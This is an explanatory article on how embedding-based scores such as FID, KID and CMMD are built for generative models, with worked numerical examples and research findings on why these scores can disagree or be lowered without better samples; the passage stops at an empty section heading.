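# Why Single-Number Quality Scores for Generative Models Can Mislead: Embedding-Based Distances That Disagree

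## How embedding-based distances are built

A generative model is a program that has learned from examples to produce new samples of the same kind, such as photographs, video clips, music or molecules. Researchers mostly rank image models by one number, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A separate neural network turns every real and every generated image into a list of numbers, and FID measures how far apart the two collections of lists are, so a lower score is better. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) call FID the de facto metric for image generation and say the field has spent nearly a decade pushing it down.

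Several other distances follow the same general plan as FID but change the network or the formula, and they do not always agree with FID. Developers save copies of a generative model, called checkpoints, during training. From one checkpoint to the next, one distance may fall while another rises, and a distance may get worse while the samples get better in some respect. This happens mostly because of how the distances are built.

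### From pixels to embeddings

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) evaluated generated images by paying annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to try to tell them from real ones. The results depended on the task's set-up and the annotators' motivation. They also changed drastically when annotators got feedback on their mistakes, because people learned where to look for flaws. The images came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. This training provides no objective function for comparing one GAN with another, so an automatic score had to come from outside the training process.

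Comparing images pixel by pixel does not reliably measure how similar they look. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, and the distance between two such lists can be large even when the images look the same. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph shifted sideways by a single pixel. A good generator of dog pictures should also produce new dogs, so no particular photograph is the right answer for any particular output. The comparison therefore has to be between the whole collection of generated images and a collection of real ones.

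Naeem and colleagues describe the usual way around both problems in three stages: embed the samples, build a distribution from each set of embeddings, and measure the discrepancy between the two distributions. The network that embeds the samples is called the encoder, and the vector it produces for each sample is that sample's embedding. For FID, the encoder is Inception-v3, a network trained to sort about a million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Its final layer computes class probabilities from 2,048 numbers, which serve as the embedding. Two pictures of a spaniel should have nearby embeddings even if few of their pixels match. Researchers use the distance between embeddings as a stand-in for how different two images look to a person, which is an unproven empirical assumption about the encoder.

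### The Inception Score, and why FID replaced it

The first widely used score of this family did not compare anything with real images. Salimans and colleagues fed each generated image x to an Inception classifier and looked at its output, the probabilities p(y|x) over the labels y. An image with a recognisable object in it should get a confident label. A varied set of images should get many different labels, so p(y), the average of those probabilities over all generated images, should be spread out. The Inception Score combines the two requirements:

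IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A higher score is better, and the maximum is the number of classes. Salimans and colleagues found that the score correlated well with human judgement. They advised computing it on a large number of samples, such as 50,000, because the score partly measures variety.

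The Inception Score is calculated without any real data, so a generator that produced only one flawless picture for each ImageNet class would get the maximum. The score can also be badly misleading for images outside those classes. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) scored eight GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms, along with a held-out set of real bedroom photographs. The real photographs got 2.36, lower than all eight models, which ranged from 2.40 to 3.46. By FID, the real photographs came first, at 2.49 against 31.95 for the best model. The model with an Inception Score of 2.40 had an FID of 292.77.

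*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proposed FID to fix the Inception Score's omission of real data. Its main evidence was a set of damage tests on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The tests added increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and black-and-white specks, and replaced a growing share of the faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage in every test, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or even moved the wrong way. Bińkowski and colleagues later found that the Inception Score behaved better on such tests than the original comparison had suggested, so that part of the case for FID may depend on details of the set-up, although the Inception Score's formula leaves out real data in any set-up.

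Heusel and colleagues also computed FID repeatedly during training and stopped when the FID of the best models no longer fell. Most laboratories have since used it the same way.

### FID step by step

The calculation goes as follows.

1. Run the real images, called the reference set, through Inception-v3 and keep the 2,048 numbers from its last pooling layer for each image.
2. Generate 50,000 images and embed them in the same way.
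3. For each of the two sets, compute the mean embedding (2,048 numbers) and the covariance matrix. The matrix has 2,048 rows and columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.
4. Pretend that each set came from a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional bell curve, with that mean and covariance, and compute the distance between the two Gaussians.

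With μ_r and S_r for the mean and covariance of the real embeddings, and μ_g and S_g for those of the generated ones, the distance is

FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( S_r + S_g − 2(S_r S_g)^(1/2) )

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power 1/2 is a matrix square root. Both terms are zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

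The squared Fréchet distance, also known as the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, is defined for any two probability distributions. It is the smallest average squared distance between paired points, over all ways of matching the points of one distribution with the points of the other. (FID is this squared quantity, despite the word "distance" in its name.) This minimum has no general formula, but for two Gaussians it equals the expression above.

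That convenience is much of the reason for step 4. Two distributions are the same only if the averages of a rich enough family of functions agree under both. Heusel and colleagues started from this fact, then kept just the mean and covariance "for practical reasons". Using a Gaussian adds the fewest assumptions beyond those two quantities.

In one dimension the whole thing fits on a line. Suppose the encoder gave a single number per image. The covariance matrices shrink to the variances σ_r² and σ_g², and the trace term becomes σ_r² + σ_g² − 2σ_rσ_g, which is a perfect square:

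FD = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

If the real embeddings have mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the generated ones have mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, the distance is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. A second generator with the right mean but a standard deviation of 1 would get a lower, and therefore better, distance of 0 + 1² = 1, although its outputs are much less varied than the first generator's. Because the distance is the sum of the squared differences in mean and standard deviation, one difference can also shrink while the total grows.

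The calculation is similar with 2,048 coordinates. If the two clouds of embeddings stretch along the same perpendicular axes, the trace term is the sum of the squared differences in standard deviation along those axes. If the axes differ, the matrix square root accounts for the misalignment.

The 50,000 images are used because of the 2,048-by-2,048 covariance matrix, which Yang and colleagues note takes far more than 2,048 samples to estimate reliably. Small samples also inflate FID, so two FIDs are comparable only at the same sample size.

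The same formula can be applied to embeddings from encoders other than Inception-v3, and each encoder gives a different Fréchet distance (FD). The most common alternative is FD-DINOv2, which uses DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The Gaussian assumption is false for Inception embeddings. Bińkowski and colleagues observe that the embedding values are never negative, because the network cuts them off at zero, and that about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. A Gaussian would produce some negative values and almost no exact zeros. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) ran three standard statistical tests on the embeddings of 30,000 photographs from the COCO collection, and all three rejected the Gaussian with near certainty. They argue that this is to be expected from a network trained to separate 1,000 classes.

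The Fréchet distance computed with the Gaussian formula can be zero even when the samples are badly wrong. Jayasumana and colleagues showed this by comparing a round two-dimensional Gaussian, used as the reference, with a mixture of four smaller clusters. They moved the clusters further apart while holding the overall mean and covariance fixed. The distance was 0.0 at every step, although by the end the two distributions looked nothing alike. They designed this artificial case to defeat the formula, and it doesn't show how often real generators do anything similar.

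Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids fitting any distribution. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two embeddings. Then

MMD² = (average k over pairs of real embeddings) + (average k over pairs of generated embeddings) − 2 × (average k over mixed pairs)

If the generated images come from the same distribution as the real ones, a mixed pair is on average as similar as a pair from within one set, and the three terms cancel. If the two sets are separated, the mixed pairs are less similar and the total is positive. The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest difference between a function's average on one set and its average on the other, among all functions of a certain smoothness. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) gives a third, geometric reading, in which the kernel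 maps every embedding into a new space and MMD² is the ordinary squared distance there between the averages of the two sets.

What MMD can detect depends on the kernel. With the plain dot product x·y it reduces to ‖μ_r − μ_g‖², the first term of the Fréchet formula, and differences in spread disappear from view. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues introduced, applies a cubic kernel to the same Inception embeddings that FID uses:

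k(x, y) = (x·y / 2048 + 1)³

The cubic kernel makes KID sensitive to variance and skewness (lopsidedness) as well as the mean. Two distributions that match in all three have a KID of zero, even if they differ in other ways. KID's practical advantage over FID is that its estimate is unbiased, so small samples make it noisier but don't push it up or down on average. Because the amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size, Bińkowski and colleagues averaged 100 estimates, each from 1,000 images.

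CMMD, the proposal of Jayasumana and colleagues, changes the encoder as well. It uses CLIP, a network that learned from 400 million captioned images to match pictures with text, and a Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / (2 × 10²) )

With this kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it detects the drift of the four clusters. In the same toy experiment, MMD rose from 0 to 244.9. Because the raw values are small, CMMD multiplies MMD² by 1,000 to make them easier to read. CLIP embeddings also fail the tests for a Gaussian distribution, but CMMD does not assume that they follow one.

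| Score | Encoder | How it compares the two sets |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception-v3 | Fréchet distance between fitted Gaussians |
| FD-DINOv2 | DINOv2 | Fréchet distance between fitted Gaussians |
| KID | Inception-v3 | MMD with a cubic kernel |
| CMMD | CLIP | MMD with a Gaussian kernel |

When FID and CMMD disagree, the cause may be the encoder, the formula, or both. Comparing FID with KID isolates the effect of the formula, and comparing FID with FD-DINOv2 isolates the effect of the encoder.

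### Fidelity and coverage

A generator can fail by making pictures that look wrong, or by making good pictures of only part of what exists in the real data. Fidelity is how realistic the individual samples are. Coverage, which many researchers call diversity, is how much of the variety in the real data the samples reproduce. All four scores in the table combine fidelity and coverage into one number, using a relative weighting that nobody chose.

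Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, proposed the pair of estimates that most researchers now use to pull them apart. Embed 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. Around each real embedding draw a ball just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour among the other real embeddings. The balls are small where real images crowd together and large where they are sparse, and together they mark out the region that real images occupy. Then

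precision = the share of generated embeddings that fall inside at least one ball around a real embedding

recall = the share of real embeddings that fall inside at least one ball around a generated embedding

Precision estimates fidelity and recall estimates coverage. The original version encodes images with VGG-16, another image classifier, and Inception-v3 gave very similar results.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed the problem with a single number by comparing four versions of StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces. Version A produced excellent faces that all resembled one another, and its FID was poor. Version B had more variety and slightly worse faces. Version C had still more variety and some distorted faces, and it got the best FID of the four. In version D nearly every face was broken but the variety remained, and its FID was almost the same as B's. Precision clearly separated B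 from D. The researchers could not name a use for which D would be the better model.

Precision and recall also have faults. A real image far from all the others gets an enormous ball, so filling that ball with poor samples can raise a generator's precision. Naeem and colleagues showed this and proposed replacements. To measure fidelity, they count how many balls around real images each generated sample lands in, which reduces the effect of one stray ball. They call this measure "density". To measure variety, they take the share of real samples whose ball contains at least one generated sample. They call this share "coverage", though it is only one way of estimating coverage in the broad sense, and recall is another.

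### The same recipe beyond images

Other fields kept the Fréchet formula and replaced the encoder. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), from *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018), uses I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in YouTube clips (*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, 2021). *Fréchet Audio Distance* (2018) introduced FAD, which uses the audio network VGGish. For molecules, the Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD) uses ChemNet. *Protein FID* (Faltings, Stark and colleagues, 2025) computes the distance in a learned space of protein structures.

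### Encoder, distance and reference set

Every score of this kind depends on three choices, and a bare figure such as "FID 2.1" does not fully specify any of them.

The encoder determines which differences between samples affect the distance. If two images get the same embedding, no formula applied afterwards can separate them. FID uses Inception-v3, which was trained on photographs with one prominent object each. Medical images look nothing like these photographs, yet FID remains the most frequently reported metric for synthetic medical images, according to *M3-Score* (2026). The encoder also sets the scale. Yang and colleagues report that Fréchet distances from different encoders can differ by orders of magnitude, so an FD-DINOv2 of 50 cannot be compared with an FID of 5. A score is also less independent when the generator it evaluates uses the same encoder. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion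 for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) presents a new sampling method for text-to-image models and reports FID, KID, FD-DINOv2 and CMMD. The method had the best FD-DINOv2 in all nine settings and the best CMMD in eight. The exception was the SeFi-Image model on COCO prompts, where the original sampler reached a CMMD of 0.559 against 0.602 for the new method (lower is better). SeFi-Image generates images in a space built on DINOv2 features, so CMMD is the more independent of the two metrics for that model.

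The choice of distance determines which features of the two sets of embeddings affect the score. The Fréchet distance uses their means and covariances. For MMD, the features depend on the kernel and its settings, so a careful report gives the bandwidth (the 10 in CMMD's kernel) along with the result.

Of these choices, papers are least likely to discuss the reference set. Standard practice is to compute the real mean and covariance from the training set, so a program that returned its training images unchanged would get a perfect score, an FID of zero. Some papers instead compare with images that the model never saw. Bińkowski and colleagues used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and Jayasumana and colleagues matched generated images with real ones that had the same captions. The reference set also determines what a good value is. Yang and colleagues measured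 an FID of 1.68 between ImageNet's validation and training photographs. Papers on many recent generators report values around or below 1.5, although people can still easily tell the generated pictures from real ones.

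## What the formula allows: a rising total with improving parts

A Fréchet distance is a sum of squared errors, so it can rise while some of those errors shrink. Whether it rises depends partly on the scale the encoder uses for each image feature. An example with made-up numbers shows both effects.

### Two checkpoints on two axes

Suppose an encoder gives two numbers for each image, and the two vary independently. For real images, both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Fréchet distance is then the squared error in the mean plus the squared error in the standard deviation, summed over the two numbers.

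Checkpoint A comes early in training. Its mean on axis 1 is off by 0.6, its standard deviation on axis 2 is 0.9, and everything else is right. By checkpoint B, the error in the mean has fallen to 0.2, but the standard deviation on axis 2 has fallen to 0.3.

FD(A) = 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37

FD(B) = 0.2² + 0.7² = 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53

B's error in the mean is a third of A's, but its total is 43% higher. If axis 1 tracked the sharpness of dog pictures and axis 2 the size of the dog in the frame, B's pictures would have nearly the right sharpness, but the dogs would all be about the same size. Some users would prefer B and others A.

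A second encoder gives the same two numbers but triples the first. The real and generated standard deviations on axis 1 both become 3, so they add no error. The errors in the mean become 1.8 and 0.6.

FD(A) = 3.24 + 0.01 = 3.25

FD(B) = 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85

The distance now falls by about three quarters for the same images. A stretch smaller than threefold would also change the ranking. If the second encoder multiplies axis 1 by c, the two distances are 0.36c² + 0.01 and 0.04c² + 0.49. These are equal when c is about 1.22, and B has the smaller distance for any larger c.

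Changing the formula can have the same effect with the original encoder. Maximum mean discrepancy with the plain dot-product kernel depends only on the means, so it falls from 0.36 to 0.04. KID's cubic kernel (with 2 in place of 2,048, since there are two coordinates) also favours B. If all the distributions are Gaussian, it gives 1.26 for A and 0.73 for B. Expanding the cube shows why:

MMD² = (3/2) × (squared difference in means) + (3/4) × (squared difference in second moments) + (1/8) × (squared difference in third moments)

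The second moments are averages of products of two coordinates, and the third moments are averages of products of three. Both are measured from zero rather than from each set's own mean, so an error in the mean enters all three terms. As a result, the cubic kernel penalizes A more heavily than the Fréchet distance does.

| Score | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Lower (better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, original encoder | 0.37 | 0.53 | A |
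| Fréchet distance, axis 1 stretched threefold | 3.25 | 0.85 | B |
| MMD², dot-product kernel, original encoder | 0.36 | 0.04 | B |
| MMD², cubic kernel, original encoder | 1.26 | 0.73 | B |

Squaring also removes the sign of each error. If the real standard deviation on an axis is 1, generators with 0.7 and 1.3 both add 0.09, although the first has too little variety and the second too much. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh et al., 2026) points out that swapping the real and generated sets leaves such a score unchanged, so it measures the size of a gap but not its kind. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) shrank and stretched a set of 2,500 real Inception embeddings around their mean and compared it with 2,500 other real embeddings. FID was nearly the same at 0.8 times the original spread as at 1.1 times. It was lowest at 0.9 times, where it was 19.43 compared with 19.50 for the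 unaltered set, so at this sample size FID slightly favoured a small loss of variety.

### Better samples, larger distance

A similar conflict arises between a Fréchet distance and any score that grades images one at a time, such as a network's prediction of how much people will like a picture. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, define per-sample quality as the average of such a score over a generator's outputs. They call it a sign reversal when a change raises both this average and the Fréchet distance.

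Changes like this must exist for almost any scoring rule. If a generator's outputs follow the real distribution exactly, its Fréchet distance is zero. Discarding the lower-scoring half of its outputs raises the average score, but it also raises the distance above zero unless the remaining half has the same mean and covariance as the whole. At the extreme, a generator could produce only the best-scoring picture. Its distance would be ‖μ_r − v‖² + Tr(S_r), where v is that picture's embedding. In the two-axis example this is at least 2, several times the distance of either checkpoint.

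Conversely, a generator with too little variety can lower its FID by adding pictures that score below its current average. A fall in FID therefore doesn't guarantee that individual pictures are better than before, or even as good.

### Which changes of scale matter

Multiplying every coordinate by the same number c multiplies the Fréchet distance by c², which changes the scale of the score but never the order of two checkpoints. Shifting all the embeddings by the same amount, or rotating real and generated embeddings together, leaves the distance unchanged. Stretching the axes unequally can change the order, as the example showed, even though it destroys no information and can be undone by dividing axis 1 by three.

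Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *AdvFD* because they were training an encoder to make the distance large, and it could do so just by producing bigger numbers. They remove the dependence on scale by whitening, which subtracts the mean of the real embeddings from every embedding and then multiplies the result by S_r^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the real covariance matrix. The real embeddings then have mean 0, standard deviation 1 in every direction, and no correlations. If one encoder's output is an invertible linear transformation of another's, plus a constant, both give the same distance after whitening. In the example, both encoders give 0.37 for A and 0.53 for B.

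Whitening measures every error in units of the real data's spread, which is only one possible choice of weights, so it doesn't make 0.37 and 0.53 the correct values. A direction in which real images hardly differ gets as much weight as one in which they differ a lot, so a tiny error in the first can dominate the total. Estimates of such small variances are also unreliable, so Gao and colleagues add 0.001 to all the variances, which makes the invariance only approximate. Whitening also would not make FID and FD-DINOv2 agree, because DINOv2 embeddings are not a linear transformation of Inception embeddings.

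### Dividing the distance by direction

It is easy to see which error grew in the two-axis example, but not with 2,048 correlated coordinates that have no obvious meaning. Lee and Kim's directional Fréchet distance divides the total among directions in the embedding space.

The derivation starts from the definition of the Fréchet distance as the lowest average squared distance for moving one Gaussian onto another. For Gaussians, the cheapest way of doing so is known exactly. It sends each point x of the real Gaussian to

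T(x) = μ_g + L(x − μ_r), where L = S_r^(−1/2) (S_r^(1/2) S_g S_r^(1/2))^(1/2) S_r^(−1/2)

T is called the optimal transport map. It shifts the centre from μ_r to μ_g, and L stretches and shears the cloud around the centre. L is symmetric and satisfies L S_r L = S_g, so the moved cloud has exactly the generated covariance. The Fréchet distance is the average squared length of the moves:

FD = E‖x − T(x)‖²

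E stands for the average over points x drawn from the real Gaussian. Each move x − T(x) is a vector, and Lee and Kim collect the average products of its coordinates in a matrix:

M = E[ (x − T(x)) (x − T(x))ᵀ ]

For a direction w of length 1, the directional Fréchet distance is the average squared length of the moves along w alone:

FD(w) = E[ (wᵀ(x − T(x)))² ] = wᵀ M w

The parts add up to the whole by Pythagoras's theorem. The squared length of a vector equals the sum of its squared components along any full set of perpendicular directions. Averaging both sides over x gives

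FD = FD(w₁) + FD(w₂) + … + FD(w_d) = Tr(M)

where d is the number of coordinates. Each part divides further into a contribution from the means and one from the covariances. Write δ for μ_r − μ_g and I for the identity matrix. The move is then x − T(x) = δ + (I − L)(x − μ_r). The second piece averages to zero, so the cross terms vanish, leaving

M = δδᵀ + (I − L) S_r (I − L)

The trace of the first term is the squared distance between the means. The trace of the second is Tr(S_r) − 2Tr(L S_r) + Tr(L S_r L), which equals the covariance term of the usual Fréchet formula.

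If the error in the mean is upward, the map for checkpoint A adds 0.6 to the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.9. M therefore has 0.36 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For checkpoint B, the diagonal entries are 0.04 and 0.49. From A to B, the total rises by 0.16 because the part along axis 1 falls by 0.32 and the part along axis 2 rises by 0.48.

How the total divides into parts, and therefore whether any part improves, depends on the directions chosen. Along the two diagonals, halfway between the axes, checkpoint A has a directional distance of 0.185 in each direction, and checkpoint B has 0.265 in each. The totals are the same as before, but now both parts get worse. Lee and Kim use the eigenvectors of M, the perpendicular directions that concentrate as much of the distance as possible in as few parts as possible. To compare several sampling settings of one image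 generator, they keep the directions from one setting fixed so that the parts are comparable. They then try to match the leading directions to recognisable concepts. In their image, video and protein studies, a few directions account for much of the distance.

The directional distance along w can differ from the Fréchet distance between the two sets' projections onto w. Suppose both sets have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on each axis, but the two coordinates are uncorrelated in the real set and have a correlation of 0.96 in the generated one. The projections onto each axis match, so their Fréchet distances are zero. The full distance is 0.80, with a directional distance of 0.40 along each axis, because the map has to move points along both axes to create the correlation. The map that is optimal for the full sets need not be optimal for their projections, and Lee and Kim prove that the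 directional distance is always at least as large as the distance between the projections.

The method explains the score exactly, but T maps one fitted Gaussian onto another, not the actual embeddings. Differences that the encoder or the Gaussian fit has removed therefore do not appear in any direction.

### Changes that the encoder discards

An encoder that stretches an axis by a factor of zero discards that feature. If the encoder in the example discarded axis 2, the Fréchet distance would be 0.36 for A and 0.04 for B. If it discarded axis 1, the distance would be 0.01 for A and 0.49 for B. Each distance would be correct for the feature its encoder retains, but the two encoders would rank the checkpoints in opposite orders.

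*An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (Jeong, 2026) gives a general argument for why the Fréchet distance can miss alterations that are obvious to a person. If someone alters each sample in a real set, for example by adding noise, and the encoder gives every altered sample nearly the same embedding as the original, the two sets of embeddings have nearly the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is close to zero. Jeong calls the set of such alterations the encoder's approximate invariance set and attributes it to the encoder's training task. A speech recogniser has to produce the same words with or without background noise, so training pushes it to discard the noise. Jeong tested six audio encoders and found that each was insensitive to different alterations.

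Discarding some information can be useful, because an encoder that kept every detail would make the distance penalise harmless variation, such as a one-pixel shift. But an encoder's training task determines what it discards, and its designers usually chose that task without considering how to judge generated samples.

Changing the formula does not help, and whitening cannot restore a feature that the encoder has removed. Using several encoders helps only if at least one retains the feature. Gao and colleagues add that the problem grows when a developer trains a generator to reduce the distance, because the generator then gets little or no penalty for errors that a fixed encoder discards.

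### Differences beyond the mean and covariance

Even with an encoder that retained everything, a Fréchet distance of zero would only mean that two sets of embeddings had the same mean and covariance. Jayasumana and colleagues' four drifting clusters were one example of two different distributions with a distance of zero. Chen proves that every distribution with some spread has such a counterpart. If the embeddings don't follow a Gaussian distribution, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is one. If they do, a counterpart can be made by replacing the bell curve along each principal axis with two equally likely values, one standard deviation above and below the mean. This keeps the mean and covariance but leaves only a finite set of points.

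A standard Gaussian and a uniform distribution over a cube whose sides run from −√3 to √3 also form such a pair. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on every axis, so the distance is zero. (Vashist and colleagues draw two different pentagons that have a distance of zero and get perfect scores on precision and recall as well.)

The counterpart can be much less varied than the original. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, give a recipe that needs only two points for each dimension. Find the principal axes of the real covariance matrix. On each axis, place one point on either side of the mean, at a distance equal to the square root of the total variance. Then give each pair of points a probability proportional to the variance along its axis. In the two-axis example, the total variance is 2 and the recipe gives four points:

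(√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2), (0, −√2)

Consider a generator that produces only four embeddings, (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2), each with probability 1/4. The variance on each axis is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The mean and covariance therefore match those of the real data, so this generator has a Fréchet distance of zero, better than A or B. For Inception's 2,048 dimensions, the same construction needs at most 4,096 embeddings.

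KID also compares third moments, but it too is zero for the four points if the real embeddings in the two-axis example are Gaussian. A Gaussian's third moments about its mean are zero, and so are those of the four points, because each point has a mirror image on the other side of the mean.

Other formulas detect the difference. Berthet and colleagues use the sliced Wasserstein distance, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It projects both sets onto a line, sorts the projected values, averages the squared differences between values of the same rank, and repeats this for many random lines. Along axis 1, the four points give the values −√2, 0, 0 and √2, and their squared distance from a bell curve is about 0.20. An earlier paper, *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021), fits a mixture of several Gaussians to each set instead of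 just one, which captures more of the set's shape.

Collecting more samples does not help the Fréchet distance distinguish between distributions with the same mean and covariance. Chen built an artificial two-cluster distribution that matched real Inception embeddings of CIFAR-10 photographs in both. With 2,000 samples in each set, its FID was 24.5, compared with 24.3 for a second set of real embeddings. With 25,000 samples, the sampling error was smaller and the scores fell to 2.00 and 1.99.

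These constructions are points in the embedding space that an encoder might never produce from an image. For instance, Inception embeddings contain no negative values, which may rule out some of the points in Berthet and colleagues' recipe. Chen therefore also took 512 small images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings approached those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The adjusted images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while other real photographs had an FID of 58.6. The comparison favours the noise because the tuning and the scoring used the same photographs, and because FID is heavily inflated for real photographs when there are only 512 of them. The experiment does prove that meaningless images with nearly the right mean and covariance exist, though nothing in particular would lead an ordinary generator to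 produce them.

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a convenient Gaussian proxy for a Wasserstein-type distance. The proxy can miss a difference between two sets of embeddings, but it never exceeds the true squared 2-Wasserstein distance between them. For any way of pairing real points with generated ones, the average squared distance depends only on the two means, the two covariances and the covariance between the paired points. Gaussians can reproduce every such combination, so the smallest average they can achieve is no larger than that of any other distributions with the same means and covariances. Apart from sampling error, a large Fréchet distance is therefore proof that the embeddings differ, but a small one is much weaker evidence that they match.

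### When scores must agree

With independent features, stretching an axis by a factor s multiplies that axis's contribution by s². Encoders that differ only in how they stretch the axes therefore apply different non-negative weights to the same errors. If the error on every axis falls, the total distance falls under all of these encoders. For example, if checkpoint B had kept A's standard deviation of 0.9 on axis 2, its distance would have been 0.05 with the original encoder and 0.37 with the stretched one, both lower than A's.

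The scores from two such encoders can therefore move in opposite directions only if there was a trade-off, with some errors shrinking while others grew. Both scores can also improve while some errors grow, if both encoders give those errors little weight. The rule is not strict for real pairs such as Inception and DINOv2, because they also combine features in different ways and discard different ones.

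These examples don't show how often training produces such trade-offs, because the numbers for A and B were picked to make the scores disagree and the four-point generator was built to defeat the formula. The frequency has to be measured, since it depends on the generator, the encoders and the reference set. For example, Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, found that the same change to one image generator's sampling procedure raised FID against some reference sets and lowered it against others.

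The algebra also does not determine which score is right. Choosing between A and B requires deciding how much an error in sharpness matters compared with a loss of variety. The embeddings contain no information about that, so it has to come from elsewhere, such as people's judgements of the pictures or how well the pictures serve a practical purpose.

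## Controlled experiments on images

Researchers can test whether real generators produce such conflicts between scores by taking a trained generator, changing one thing about its output and recalculating the scores. Because the network stays the same, any difference beyond sampling noise comes from that change.

### Selecting images by ImageNet class

Only one layer separates Inception's embedding from its class probabilities, so the embedding is close to a list of the ImageNet classes that a picture resembles. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) tested how much FID depends on those classes, using StyleGAN2 models trained separately on faces, cats, cars, places and dogs.

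They first located the parts of a picture that affect FID most. They computed the mean and covariance for 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and traced its effect on FID back to regions of that image. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, and in the face pictures the most sensitive regions were usually outside the face, around whatever object matched Inception's most probable class, such as a seat belt or a bow tie. In the cat pictures, these regions were mostly on the cat, since ImageNet has several classes of cat.

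The researchers then lowered FID without altering any image. They sorted 50,000 real images by Inception's most probable class and counted each class. From the generator's output they kept an image only if its class still had room, until the class counts matched. FID fell by 8% to 11%, depending on the dataset. For faces it went from 5.30 to 4.70, while repeated evaluations of the same generator had a standard deviation of only 0.04. (Software can matter even more. The same face generator scored 3.69 with the copy of Inception-v3 that comes with PyTorch, a programming library, instead of the original TensorFlow copy.)

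A stronger version of the test optimised FID directly. For most of the datasets, the researchers generated 250,000 images, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimise the FID of the weighted set. They then drew 50,000 images using the weights as probabilities, so some images could appear more than once. The FID for faces fell to 1.78. The researchers also scored the selected images in other ways to check whether they were better.

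| Score | Encoder | Fall for faces | Range over five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception-v3 | 66% | 42–72% |
| KID | Inception-v3 | 88% | 87–96% |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | Inception-v3 | 88% | 87–95% |
| Fréchet distance | ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier | 37% | 17–42% |
| Fréchet distance | SwAV, trained without labels | 13% | 6–17% |
| Fréchet distance | CLIP | 4% | 4–11% |

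Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear improvement in the images, although they write that a 60% improvement in FID would normally count as a major breakthrough and should be easy to see. The 10% of images with the largest weights had about as many visible flaws as the 10% with the smallest.

MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which also detects differences beyond the mean and covariance, fell by at least 87% on every dataset, so the selected images' Inception embeddings did move closer to those of the real images. The problem is therefore mainly in what Inception encodes, and a better formula on the same embeddings would not have revealed it.

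There are two objections to this reading. First, matching the number of seat belts and bow ties in the real photographs does make the generated set slightly more faithful, and the 4% fall with CLIP may reflect that. Second, percentages from different encoders don't share a scale, so the CLIP distance might be less sensitive in general. A comparison of two GANs provides some evidence against the second objection.

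### A GAN trained with ImageNet features

A generator could gain the same advantage by accident if its training involved an ImageNet classifier. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator, the network that tells real images from generated ones, receives its input through a classifier already trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained it on faces and compared it with a StyleGAN2 model that had roughly the same FID and similar recall. The Projected FastGAN faces had many more distortions. With CLIP embeddings, StyleGAN2's Fréchet distance was about 40% lower, in line with the visible difference.

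*Projected GANs Converge Faster* (2021), which introduced the training method, includes a human preference study of three GANs and real photographs. For the realism of faces, StyleGAN2-ADA, a variant of StyleGAN2, received 32% of the preferences and Projected GAN received 5%. For variety, they received 24% and 12%.

But faces were an unusual case. Over all ten datasets, Projected GAN led by 25% to 15% for realism and by 27% to 14% for variety, which largely agreed with the automatic scores. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also judged their own FID-matched pair by eye, without a new rating study. The two GANs differ in both architecture and pretraining, so this comparison is less controlled than the selection tests. It still makes it plausible that, as they argue, the pretrained classifier leads the generator to copy ImageNet-like details, which lowers FID more than it improves the faces.

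### Damaged and unfinished images

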